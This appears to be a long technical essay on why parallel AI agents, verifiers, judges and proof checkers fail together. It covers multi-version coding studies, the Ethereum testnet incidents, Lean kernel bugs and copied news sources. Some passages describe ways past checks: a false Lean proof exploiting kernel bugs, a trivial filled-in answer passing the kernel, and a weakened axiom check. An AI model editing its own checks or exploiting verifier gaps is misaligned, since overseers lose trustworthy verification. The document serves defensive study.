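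| What the group shares or mixes | Three programs, shared | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, shared | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models clearly reduced joint failure. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. This matches the failure patterns, since two programs' failures overlapped more when the same model wrote both. The best-matched pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. Some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing, and one such pair became less reliable with five programs.

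The gain in overall reliability was small. On average, a single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a vote among three programs and 91% for a vote among five. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97%, just below the 98% GPT-OSS reached alone. As with Hossain and colleagues' panel of judges, a developer should compare the mixed group with its best member before paying for the extra versions.

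The percentages in the table probably overstate how much the models' shared tendencies matter. The independence baseline treats the tests within a category as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that uneven difficulty alone makes failures coincide. The comparison between shared and mixed groups is more informative because both use the same kind of baseline. Most of the models were also small or old by late 2026 standards. Stronger models in the study had more distinctive failure patterns, but repeated samples from any one of them still often failed together.

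Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same fault. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. The researchers read the code and found that most of the programs made the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Counting failure patterns would have greatly overstated the programs' diversity.

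### Varying the environment

Two correct copies of a tool can give different answers if they run in different environments. An agent's environment includes the operating system, the installed software and its settings, and any simulated world or stored data the agent uses. Developers usually start every agent from the same system image, a saved copy of a machine's operating system and programs. This makes runs easy to reproduce, but a fault in the image affects every agent.

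| What differs between agents | What a disagreement can expose |
|---|---|
| System image | A missing program, a wrong default such as the time zone, or code that works on only one operating system |
| Library version | A bug or change of behaviour in one release of shared code |
| Simulator | A result that depends on one simulator's errors or simplifications |
| Data snapshot | A record that was incomplete or wrong when someone saved the data, or that has changed since |

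Running a program on a different system can reveal an error, as one of the 1986 faults shows. The programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in that part of memory. Only some systems clear memory in advance, so the same program could behave differently from one system to another. A developer who ran it on only one system might see a plausible value every time. In Knight and Leveson's tests, this fault caused 607 failures.

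Compilers can introduce errors into correct code. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite C functions in C and Go, then used a proof tool to check that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. Of 600 rewrites, 170 passed. The system then combined equivalent versions into one program that stops if their outputs disagree. In tests on three known bugs in the Clang compiler, the original function compiled incorrectly each time and silently returned a wrong value. The rewritten versions were unaffected, even with the same compiler, and the combined program stopped instead of returning the wrong value. A two-version function took about twice as long to run on average.

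Simulators need more care, because their creators may have used the same measurements. Suppose an agent is planning how a robot arm should lift a pump. The plan might succeed in one simulator only because that simulator sets friction too high. A second simulator with separately written physics could reveal the problem, but not if both take their friction values from the same incorrect table.

Two snapshots can disagree even when neither contains an error. Copies of the certificate register from Monday and Friday will differ if the issuing body withdrew the certificate on Wednesday. If two agents have Monday's copy and one has Friday's, a majority vote gives the outdated answer. The merging rule must therefore use the date of each snapshot. Engineers faced a similar problem in the early 1980s. Shepherd, Martin and Morris proposed that two versions of a control program should read sensor data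 from adjacent moments, so that one problematic reading would be less likely to make both fail. Their system had to correct for the time difference before it compared the outputs.

Running agents in different environments is often more useful for detecting problems than for choosing an answer by majority vote. If two of three system images contain an old library with a bug, the majority will reproduce the bug. But when the agents' results disagree, the developer can work out which component to inspect, provided that the images differ in only a few known ways.

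The evidence here consists of individual faults and does not show how often varied environments prevent agents from failing together. In their 2026 experiment, Ron and colleagues explicitly excluded network outages, crashes of external tools and other faults that arise while a program is running.

### Changing the input to one program

If only one version of a tool exists, a developer can still vary its input. Paul Ammann and John Knight called this "data diversity" in a paper included in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987). Many programs fail only on special cases, so a slightly different but equally valid form of the input may avoid the fault. For example, a program that needs only the relative positions of points should give the same answer if the developer rotates the whole set or moves it to another part of the map.

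Ammann and Knight describe two ways to use different forms of the same input. In an N-copy system, several copies of one program run in parallel, each on a different form of the input, and the system chooses an output by vote. In a retry block, the program runs once and the system checks the result. If the result fails the check, the program runs again on a new form of the input.

They tested retry blocks on faults from the 1986 programs. They moved each point a small distance in a random direction, since radar readings have limited precision. The coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and the displacements were 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. Larger displacements were more likely to move a point out of the region where the program failed. Results varied greatly between faults, because some caused failures in tiny regions of the input space and others in regions billions of times larger. A small displacement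 easily moves a point out of a tiny region but leaves it inside a large one.

Their formula shows the limit. Let $p$ be the chance that the original run fails, and let $Q$ be the chance that a new form of the same input fails too, which varies between faults and inputs. With $n$ retries and a perfect check, the retry block fails with probability

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[Q^n]$$

Suppose half of a tool's failures come from a boundary fault with $Q=0.1$, and half from a wrong formula with $Q=1$. One retry leaves 55% of the failures, and three retries leave just over 50%. More retries cannot bring this below 50%, because the wrong formula fails on every form of the input.

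In the circle example, rotating or moving the three points does not change the size of their circumcircle, so the program would still calculate a radius of 13 instead of the correct 5. Shifting each point by 0.01 would barely change that result. Data diversity is suited to boundary cases and rounding problems, but catching a wrong formula requires a separately written program. An agent can also use data diversity with its own tools by reordering a table's rows or converting units before calling a tool again, as long as the change should not affect the answer.

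### When separate programs share a setting

In a well-documented case from outside AI, separately written programs failed together on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger maintained by a network of computers. Separate teams write the programs, called clients, that process Ethereum's transactions. Participants called validators run these clients and vote on each new block of transactions. On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, a test network.

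After the upgrade, clients needed the address of the contract (a program stored on the blockchain) that receives validators' deposits. This address differs between the main network and the test networks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five teams, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had not set the right address for Holesky. Their clients accepted an invalid block. Erigon and Reth rejected it, according to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*.

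Because most validators used one of the three misconfigured clients, a large majority voted for the invalid block. The network then could not finalise new blocks, which would have made them practically irreversible (Seri-Levi, *The Pectra Holesky Incident*). Lighthouse, a separate program that follows the validators' votes, became stuck on the invalid chain because that chain had the most support. Its developers had to add an option that let operators reject the bad block by hand. The network eventually recovered, but so many validators had left that removing them all would have taken about a year. Developers launched a new test network, Hoodi, partly to test the full process again (Beiko, 2025, *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*).

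EtherWorld reports that some of the three clients used an address made up entirely of zeros and others used the main network's address. In answers published by the Ethereum Foundation, Geth's developers say that they had not set deposit addresses for Holesky or for Sepolia, another test network. The teams had therefore made much the same omission separately, and their different wrong values led to the same wrong decision. Comparing the five clients' settings before the upgrade would have exposed the disagreement. Developers who give agents separate tools can likewise compare the tools' addresses, units, time zones and other settings that should match.

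Separate clients were still useful. Two of them rejected the block, and developers identified the cause within an hour. But the network's voting rule favoured the majority, so the correct minority could not prevent the failure.

Nine days later, the same upgrade caused a different joint failure on Sepolia. The specification told clients to treat every event from the deposit contract as a deposit and to report an error if it had the wrong form, but Sepolia's contract also produced token transfer events. *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap* (van der Wijden, 2025) says that all the clients followed the specification and therefore could only produce empty blocks once deposits arrived. *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) says that the problem affected many clients, that Sepolia's unusual configuration caused it, and that it could not have occurred on the main network. Unlike on Holesky,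 where a correct client could disagree with a misconfigured one, the error on Sepolia came from following the specification correctly.

Writing more programs from the same specification would not have helped. The Shape of Code says that researchers often suggest the shared specification as a cause of joint failures, but that no known published study has tested this. A developer could have two people write separate specifications and compare them, as Ramamoorthy and colleagues did with formal specifications before the 1986 experiment. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person wrote all three, so that person's misunderstandings could have reached every program.

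## Using separately written tests and verifiers

Separate documents, tools and environments can make parallel attempts fail in different ways, but many systems then send every attempt to the same verifier. A verifier is a test suite, program, proof checker or model that accepts or rejects an attempt. In best-of-N selection, agents produce N candidate answers and the system submits one that the verifier accepts. If a test suite for the date calculator never tests a period that includes 29 February, it will pass a calculator that ignores leap days, no matter which agent wrote the calculator or what that agent had read.

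### How more attempts find a blind spot

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, and a task is too hard for any of the agents. With one attempt, a wrong answer passes 10% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one wrong answer passes 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time, and with fifty attempts, 99.5% of the time. This assumes that each attempt makes a different mistake. Ten copies of the same mistake would all pass or all fail. Variety therefore does harm here, because ten different mistakes are more likely to include one that the verifier misses.

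For tasks that the agents can sometimes solve, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let $a$ be the probability that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it, and let $s$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt at all. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, it submits a right one with probability

$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

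The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which rises towards 1 with more attempts. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and more attempts do not change it. The table uses agents that are right 20% of the time and a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | At least one is right | System submits a right answer | System submits a wrong answer |
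|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 8% |
| 3 | 49% | 43% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 67% | 28% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 70% | 30% |

The share of problems that at least one attempt solves approaches 100%, but the system's success rate levels off at 70%. The gap can be larger in practice. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, it got at least one right answer on 98% of them, but the accuracy of a majority vote over its answers stayed near 43%.

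An answer that passes only after many rejections is less trustworthy than one that passes on the first attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of being right on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, and the verifier is the same as before. An answer that passes on the first attempt is then right 76% of the time. That falls to 26% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt and to 1.5% if it comes on the tenth, because by then the task is probably one that the agents can't solve. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for mathematical reasoning and reports measurements that show the same pattern.

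A verifier's error rate also depends on which model's answers it checks. Iyengar compared published results for the same programs on the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and on a much larger test suite. Many programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. On average, the original tests had accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in line with the model's accuracy, probably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on cases that the original tests omit. A developer who upgrades the agents but keeps the old tests therefore needs to measure the tests' error rate again.

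### Requiring two verifiers to accept

Now suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers, and the system submits only answers that both accept. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of wrong answers pass. If each accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that passes both is

$$f^2+\rho f(1-f)$$

With $f=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the probability that both verifiers accept a given wrong answer is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%. Once the first verifier has accepted a wrong answer, the second accepts it 55% of the time.

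Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer also discards more right answers. If each verifier independently rejects 5% of right answers, both accept 0.95² = 90.25% of them, so the system discards 9.75%. The next table applies these rates to the same agents as before.

| Verifiers | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Success, 1 attempt | Success, 10 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
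| One | 10% | 5% | 19% | 67% | 70% |
| Two, independent errors on wrong answers | 1% | 9.75% | 18% | 84% | 96% |
| Two, correlated at 0.5 on wrong answers | 5.5% | 9.75% | 18% | 74% | 80% |
| Two that accept the same wrong answers | 10% | 9.75% | 18% | 66% | 69% |

A second verifier with the same blind spots as the first does slight harm, because it removes only right answers. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when verifiers err independently, each one multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the ratio of its acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier multiplies the odds by only 1.7.

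Strict checking suits systems that make many attempts, because if the verifier rejects one correct answer, another may pass. With a single attempt, a wrongly rejected answer has no replacement. Iyengar analysed a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, using a language model to estimate whether each repair was correct. With one attempt and no filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. Discarding repairs that the verifier rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%. The best policy used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two attempts and a stricter filter for four or more.

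### Keeping the code's mistakes out of the tests

Two test suites can share a blind spot because one model wrote both, their writers copied expected results from the code, or the task description was misleading. Some faults are also hard for anyone to catch, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory of uneven difficulty would predict. The main ways of making tests differ address different causes.

| Method | Shared mistake it can remove | Shared mistake it leaves |
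|---|---|---|
| Writing tests without sight of the code | Treating the code's output as the correct result | A misreading the model makes whenever it reads the task |
| Having another model write the tests | A misreading peculiar to the first model | Misreadings common to both models, and errors in the task description |
| Property-based tests, which check a general rule on many generated inputs | Overlooking the same unusual inputs | Faults that do not break the chosen rule |
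| Comparing outputs with a reference program | A wrong formula in the code and in hand-calculated examples | Any fault the reference program also has |
| Hidden tests written by a person | Misreadings common among models, and code fitted to visible tests | The person's own misreadings and omissions |

A 24-month certificate issued on 1 March 2023 should run to 1 March 2025, but a calculator that adds 730 days gives 28 February. An agent that has just written this calculator might write a test that expects 28 February, while an agent that reads only the task has a better chance of expecting 1 March. A property-based test could check that the expiry date falls on the same day of the month as the issue date, apart from special cases at month ends, and would find the fault quickly. A test that checks only that a later issue date never gives an earlier expiry date would miss the fault, however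 many inputs it tried. If the specification wrongly gives the term as 730 days, even a careful person writing hidden tests will probably expect 28 February.

The reference program also needs to be developed separately from the programs it checks. In Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, 18 of 48 programs failed on the same circle problem, so a reference program written by the same agents could easily have had the same fault.

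*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) provides direct evidence for the first method. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, the researchers chose the hardest fault from the faulty programs that ran without crashing and failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests. The models then wrote tests, either in a fresh session with only the task description or in the same conversation as the faulty code. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

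Tests from the fresh session detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. Adding the task description to the code barely changed detection, which suggests that the models inferred correct behaviour from the code.

Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question and revise its own tests, did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it revised them this way and 4,374 from the task description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Nearly all the suites ran more than 90% of the code's lines, so coverage does not explain the difference either. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the fault less often than the others, but were more likely to flag it when they did. Konstantinou and colleagues think the expected results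 in the tests are the likely cause, though they did not check those results directly.

The same model wrote the code and the tests throughout, so the gain came entirely from separating the sessions. This change takes little effort and is probably the first one to make. The separate tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. The selection of hard faults partly explains this, and the experiment does not show how much another model or a human tester would add.

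Asking a language model judge to write tests before it grades code does not reliably remove its biases. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), judges that wrote tests first remained biased under most conditions, and their average accuracy without the biasing features fell from 71.6% to 66.75%.

### Several judges for the same answer

Iyengar also used existing verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The share would have been about 15% if the judges had been independent and equally lenient, and the wrong answers equally hard to detect.

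More votes do not correct errors that most judges share. If six of eight judges accept a wrong answer, one call to a randomly chosen judge accepts it 75% of the time, but a majority vote over nine such calls accepts it 95% of the time. If only two of the eight accept it, the same vote reduces the acceptance rate from 25% to 5%. Voting therefore raises the share of accepted answers that are right only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers.

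| Change from one call to a majority of nine | MATH-500 | GPQA (difficult science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Up 5% | Down 25% |
| Acceptance of right answers | Up 3% | Up 7% |
| Change in final accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The first two rows are relative changes. The same panel was nearly useless on one benchmark and worthwhile on the other, so a developer has to test a panel on the kind of task it will judge. That test has to measure more than average error rates. On GPQA with 64 attempts, average error rates implied a gain of 10 points, but the real gain was 4.8 because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

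Calling one judge repeatedly adds even less. *FUSE* (2026), which presents a way to combine verifiers without labelled examples, shows that averaging many calls removes the judge's random variation but does not change its average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It cites earlier results in which five calls to a strong verifier typically did no better than one.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers into one score. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score reached 86–93% on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA it reached only about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. The Weaver paper warns that verifiers that often accept wrong answers can limit even a combined system. It argues that when there are many candidates,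 a verifier can miss some right answers as long as the ones it accepts are reliable.

### Better selection or more varied attempts

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between more varied agents and a better way of picking among their answers. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy (2026) varied both on 42 tasks, including code review, fiction and policy analysis. One team was three copies of Claude Opus, and the other combined Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often each arrangement's result beat a single Opus answer, counting ties as half a win.

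| Team and merging rule | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, judges select | 81% | 61% |
| Three copies of Opus, judges select | 51% | 50% |
| Different models, agents vote | 50% | 51% |
| Different models, another model blends the answers | 18% | 31% |

The original judges had also selected the winning answers, so their scores partly measure their agreement with themselves. The advantages shrank by more than half when the scores came from two independent judges that had taken no part in the selection.

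Maryanskyy concludes that selector quality may matter more than variety among the generators. The poor result for blending supports this, but in the other comparisons the two had nearly equal effects. With the original judges, replacing the vote with judge selection added 31 points and replacing the copies with different models added 30. With the independent judges, each change added about 11. Neither change helped without the other, because a weak selector could not make use of varied answers and good judges had little to choose from among three similar ones.

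A simple model in the paper gives the point at which variety starts to pay. Let $M$ be the average quality of the varied team's answers, $O$ the expected quality of its best answer, and $\mu$ the average quality of the best single model. The selector must capture at least this fraction of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one:

$$s^*=\frac{\mu-M}{O-M}$$

If the best single model averages 80 points, the varied team averages 74, and the team's best answer averages 86, the threshold is (80 − 74)/(86 − 74) = 0.5. A selector must therefore capture more than half of the gap between the team's average and its best answer to beat the single model. Maryanskyy estimated a threshold of about 0.57 in a pilot study.

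Maryanskyy's model assumes that a selector gains almost nothing by choosing among the outputs of copies of one model. That may be true for essays, but it isn't for mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem on 27% of single attempts, while ten attempts include a right answer 61% of the time. Iyengar's results still agree with Maryanskyy's conclusion. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, gained 1.6 points on MATH, compared with about 5 if the models had failed independently. The majority vote was 55 points below the oracle union, so better selection could have gained far more.

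### Independent proof checkers

Formal proof has the strictest verifiers. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. People and AI systems may use complicated software to produce a proof, but a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) recommends replaying the proof from scratch with external checkers, ideally independent implementations of the kernel.

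Lean's *Comparator* checks proofs from untrusted authors against a separately written statement of the theorem. The person who wants the proof states the theorem in a challenge file, and the prover supplies a solution file. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and exports them as data. It checks that they state the same theorem using the same definitions, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then replays the proof in Lean's kernel. The user can also have it replay the proof in nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, in which case a false proof must pass both kernels.

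In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation that the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda accepted in the place that Lean's kernel did not check. The latest version of nanoda already had a fix, and Lean (2026) urged anyone checking potentially malicious proofs to update both programs.

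A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code. Kumar's proof therefore needed only one bug to pass both, but two separate bugs to pass the official kernel and nanoda.

In August and September, Lean (2026) reported three more kernel faults, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

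| Fault in Lean's kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| The answer to an equality check could depend on earlier checks | Rejected both false proofs |
| A faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof too |
| A memory counter could overflow | Unaffected |

Separate programs can also depend on the same library. Older versions of GMP, which Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, had bugs that could make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. Lean (2026) points out that kernels without GMP would catch such errors. All these cases needed deliberately constructed input, so they do not show how often two checkers would fail together on a proof written in good faith.

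The Kernel Arena, a public comparison that Lean hosts, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026 and ran them on 97 invalid and 150 valid proofs. The official kernel and many others classified every proof correctly. But six checkers, written in five programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof. Some checkers are variants of one another, so fewer than 36 are independent.

Proof checkers, too, can reject valid proofs. In the same tests, lean4lean rejected a valid proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow that the official kernel accepted. A rule that required every checker to accept a proof would have blocked it.

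A second kernel can catch errors only in the parts of a proof that it re-checks. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a proof in which compiled programs carry out large calculations, and Lean accepts their results without a kernel check. An independent kernel can replay the rest of the proof but not these calculations. In a small test, the researchers got Lean to accept a contradiction with a compiled program that no longer matched its definition. They then produced a second proof in which the kernel evaluates every check.

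A different kind of check may catch errors that a kernel misses. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* notes that the malformed definition from the Collatz proof causes an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written as ordinary Lean code. The post also records a $256 bet between two specialists on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and then withstand at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny.

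### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a purchasing department wants a proof that its software never promises more pumps than the department has in stock. The person translating this into Lean represents stock and orders as natural numbers and writes the requirement as "stock minus orders is never below zero". In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the statement is true even if the department has two pumps and has promised three. Every correct checker will accept a proof of this statement, but the proof doesn't show that the software never oversells.

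*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) searched for such faults in five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Its automated tools raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the tools certified a fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or contradictory assumptions, which make any theorem trivial to prove. The counts include repeated copies of some problems, so they are not an error rate. Automated tools also cannot decide in general whether a statement means what its author intended.

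Adding assumptions is another way to prove less than the reader expects. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project that automatically checked which axioms its main theorems used. This check detects an unproved claim added as an axiom but not the same claim added as a condition in the theorem, so the project also relied on other checks and on mathematicians reading the statement. At one point, a change to the project relaxed the list of expected axioms, and an audit found it 14 minutes later. The people or agents writing a proof should not be able to edit the checks used to verify it.

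Comparator's fixed challenge file prevents a prover from changing the theorem, but some challenges leave part of the statement for the prover to fill in. In an example from Lean's documentation, the prover must determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. It could fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The kernel would accept this proof, so Lean requires a further verifier, possibly a person, for all such answers.

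Two people can apply input diversification to the statement itself by formalising the original problem separately and then trying to prove the two versions equivalent. If one used natural numbers for the pumps and the other used integers, which can be negative, the proof would fail and expose the mistake. If both misunderstood the department's request in the same way, the proof would succeed and the mistake would go unnoticed.

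## When different sources descend from one origin

Two formal statements of one misunderstood request agree because they share an origin. Documents can also share an origin, often less visibly. Suppose the purchasing department stops sending its three agents to the same trade directory and gives each a different trade website. All three websites list the withdrawn certificate as renewed because they relied on the same mistaken press release from the supplier, so the agents' errors still have a common cause.

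*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on AI agents with long-term memory, calls it "false corroboration" when an agent retrieves several summaries, snippets or paraphrases of one source and treats them as independent agreement. In Bara's terms, the three websites add readers but no origins, so the errors in the press release still limit the precision of the result.

### Search products that share an index

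Some search providers use their own software to visit web pages and build an index. Others buy or scrape results from a company that does. Suppose three agents each use a different provider and make no reading errors, and each index holds an outdated copy of the relevant page on 5% of tasks. If the providers use three separate indexes that are outdated independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong on only 0.7% of tasks. If two of the providers resell results from the same index, the vote is wrong whenever that index is outdated, which is 5% of the time, the same error rate as with a single provider.

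Search tools with different names can draw on the same index. Serper and SerpApi both return Google's results, so an agent on Serper and an agent on SerpApi use the same index. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that it takes most of its ordinary web links from Microsoft's Bing. Brave announced in 2023 that it had stopped taking web results from Bing and was serving them from its own index, so an agent on Brave and an agent on Serper use different indexes.

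A product's supplier can also change. On 11 August 2025, Microsoft closed the Bing Search APIs, through which many developers obtained Bing's results, and directed them to a service that supplies Bing results to agents on its Azure cloud platform. Products that relied on the old APIs had to find another supplier, and any two that chose the same one would have lost their independence without any visible change.

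Reselling Google's results is legally contested. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, accusing it of bypassing technical protections to scrape and sell search results. Two months earlier, Reddit had sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others over Reddit content taken from Google's results. If a court or a technical block stopped this scraping, several search tools with different names could fail on the same day.

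Agents can do part of their work without a search index. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that query a search engine and agents that reach pages by following links. An agent that starts from the issuing body's home page, for example, can follow links to the register. But even agents with entirely separate indexes can find the same press release on different websites.

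### One story in many newspapers

Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many related pieces of evidence about consciousness, adds in a footnote that two different newspapers using the same news agency story are better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but not as good as separate reporting. One newspaper might correct a figure that the other misprinted, but neither can correct the agency's mistake unless it does its own reporting.

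Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common such copying is. They took a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017–2019, published by 6,877 outlets, and searched for pairs from different outlets that shared most of their five-word sequences. The search linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most groups of linked articles involved only two outlets, but 165 groups involved 11 to 50.

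They then classified 150 of the detected pairs by how the articles were related.

| Relationship | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Shared between titles of one owner | 40 |
| Syndicated content, such as a column or a broadcast network's story | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match, usually caused by shared standard text such as a login notice | 27 |

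An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two authors separately checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and they agreed every time on whether one article depended on the other or on a common source. The second row matters to anyone assigning newspapers to agents, because two newspapers with different names and websites may share an owner and publish the same articles.

The 18.9% is a lower bound, partly because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection, so many articles' copies were missing from it. The program also compares wording, so it can miss copies that have been rewritten. When Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 articles each while keeping the facts, the program linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. Journalists rewrite agency stories too. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study of British national newspapers in which most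 articles relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material.

### Pages that copy Wikipedia

Two sources can also copy from each other. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Newspapers later used the name, and Wikipedia then cited a newspaper article as its source, as Eric Randall recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014. An agent that read Wikipedia and an agent that read the newspaper would have agreed, and checking Wikipedia's citation would have seemed to confirm the name. Only the dates would have shown that Wikipedia had it first. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so a developer can check whether a claim appeared there before the publication now cited for it.

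Jeong and colleagues tested an agent that searches the web alongside one that reads Wikipedia. The web agent may read three sites that copied from Wikipedia without ever opening Wikipedia itself, so different web addresses are not enough to make the two agents' sources independent.

Automatic checks can make the same mistake. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that raises its rating of a claim when a second, independent chain of sources supports it. In one test, the system treated English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia as independent because separate communities edit them, and it found corroboration in all 603 cases. But editors of the simple version can work from the full article, and the paper presents this as a test of the system's mechanics, not a clean test of independence. The system correctly did not raise the rating in control cases where its records showed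 a shared upstream source, so it depends on those records being complete.

### How models respond to repeated claims

Copied claims do more damage if the model that merges the reports treats repetition as confirmation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations. When each version appeared once, the models tended to prefer a government source to a social media user. When the social media version appeared twice, every model switched to preferring it.

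The models were responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Two copies of the table moved their preference by 33.9 percentage points on average when the copies came from two different users, and by 30.0 when they came from the same user. A single table that named both users as its sources moved it by only 6.2 points. Instructing the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore their original preferences.

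Paraphrases of one document can be more persuasive than separate documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked four models contested yes-or-no questions and gave them documents that opposed their initial answers. The models changed their answers on 63–68% of questions when the documents were distinct and on 70–77% when they were paraphrases of one document. Distinct documents had more effect when there were only one or two. The advantage of paraphrases also shrank when the models had already seen a document on each side, and in that case distinct documents influenced the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, more than paraphrases did.

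Metales and colleagues had models judge whether claims were true. The 80 false claims were about invented people, so the models could rely only on the reports. The table shows how many false claims each model accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
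| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

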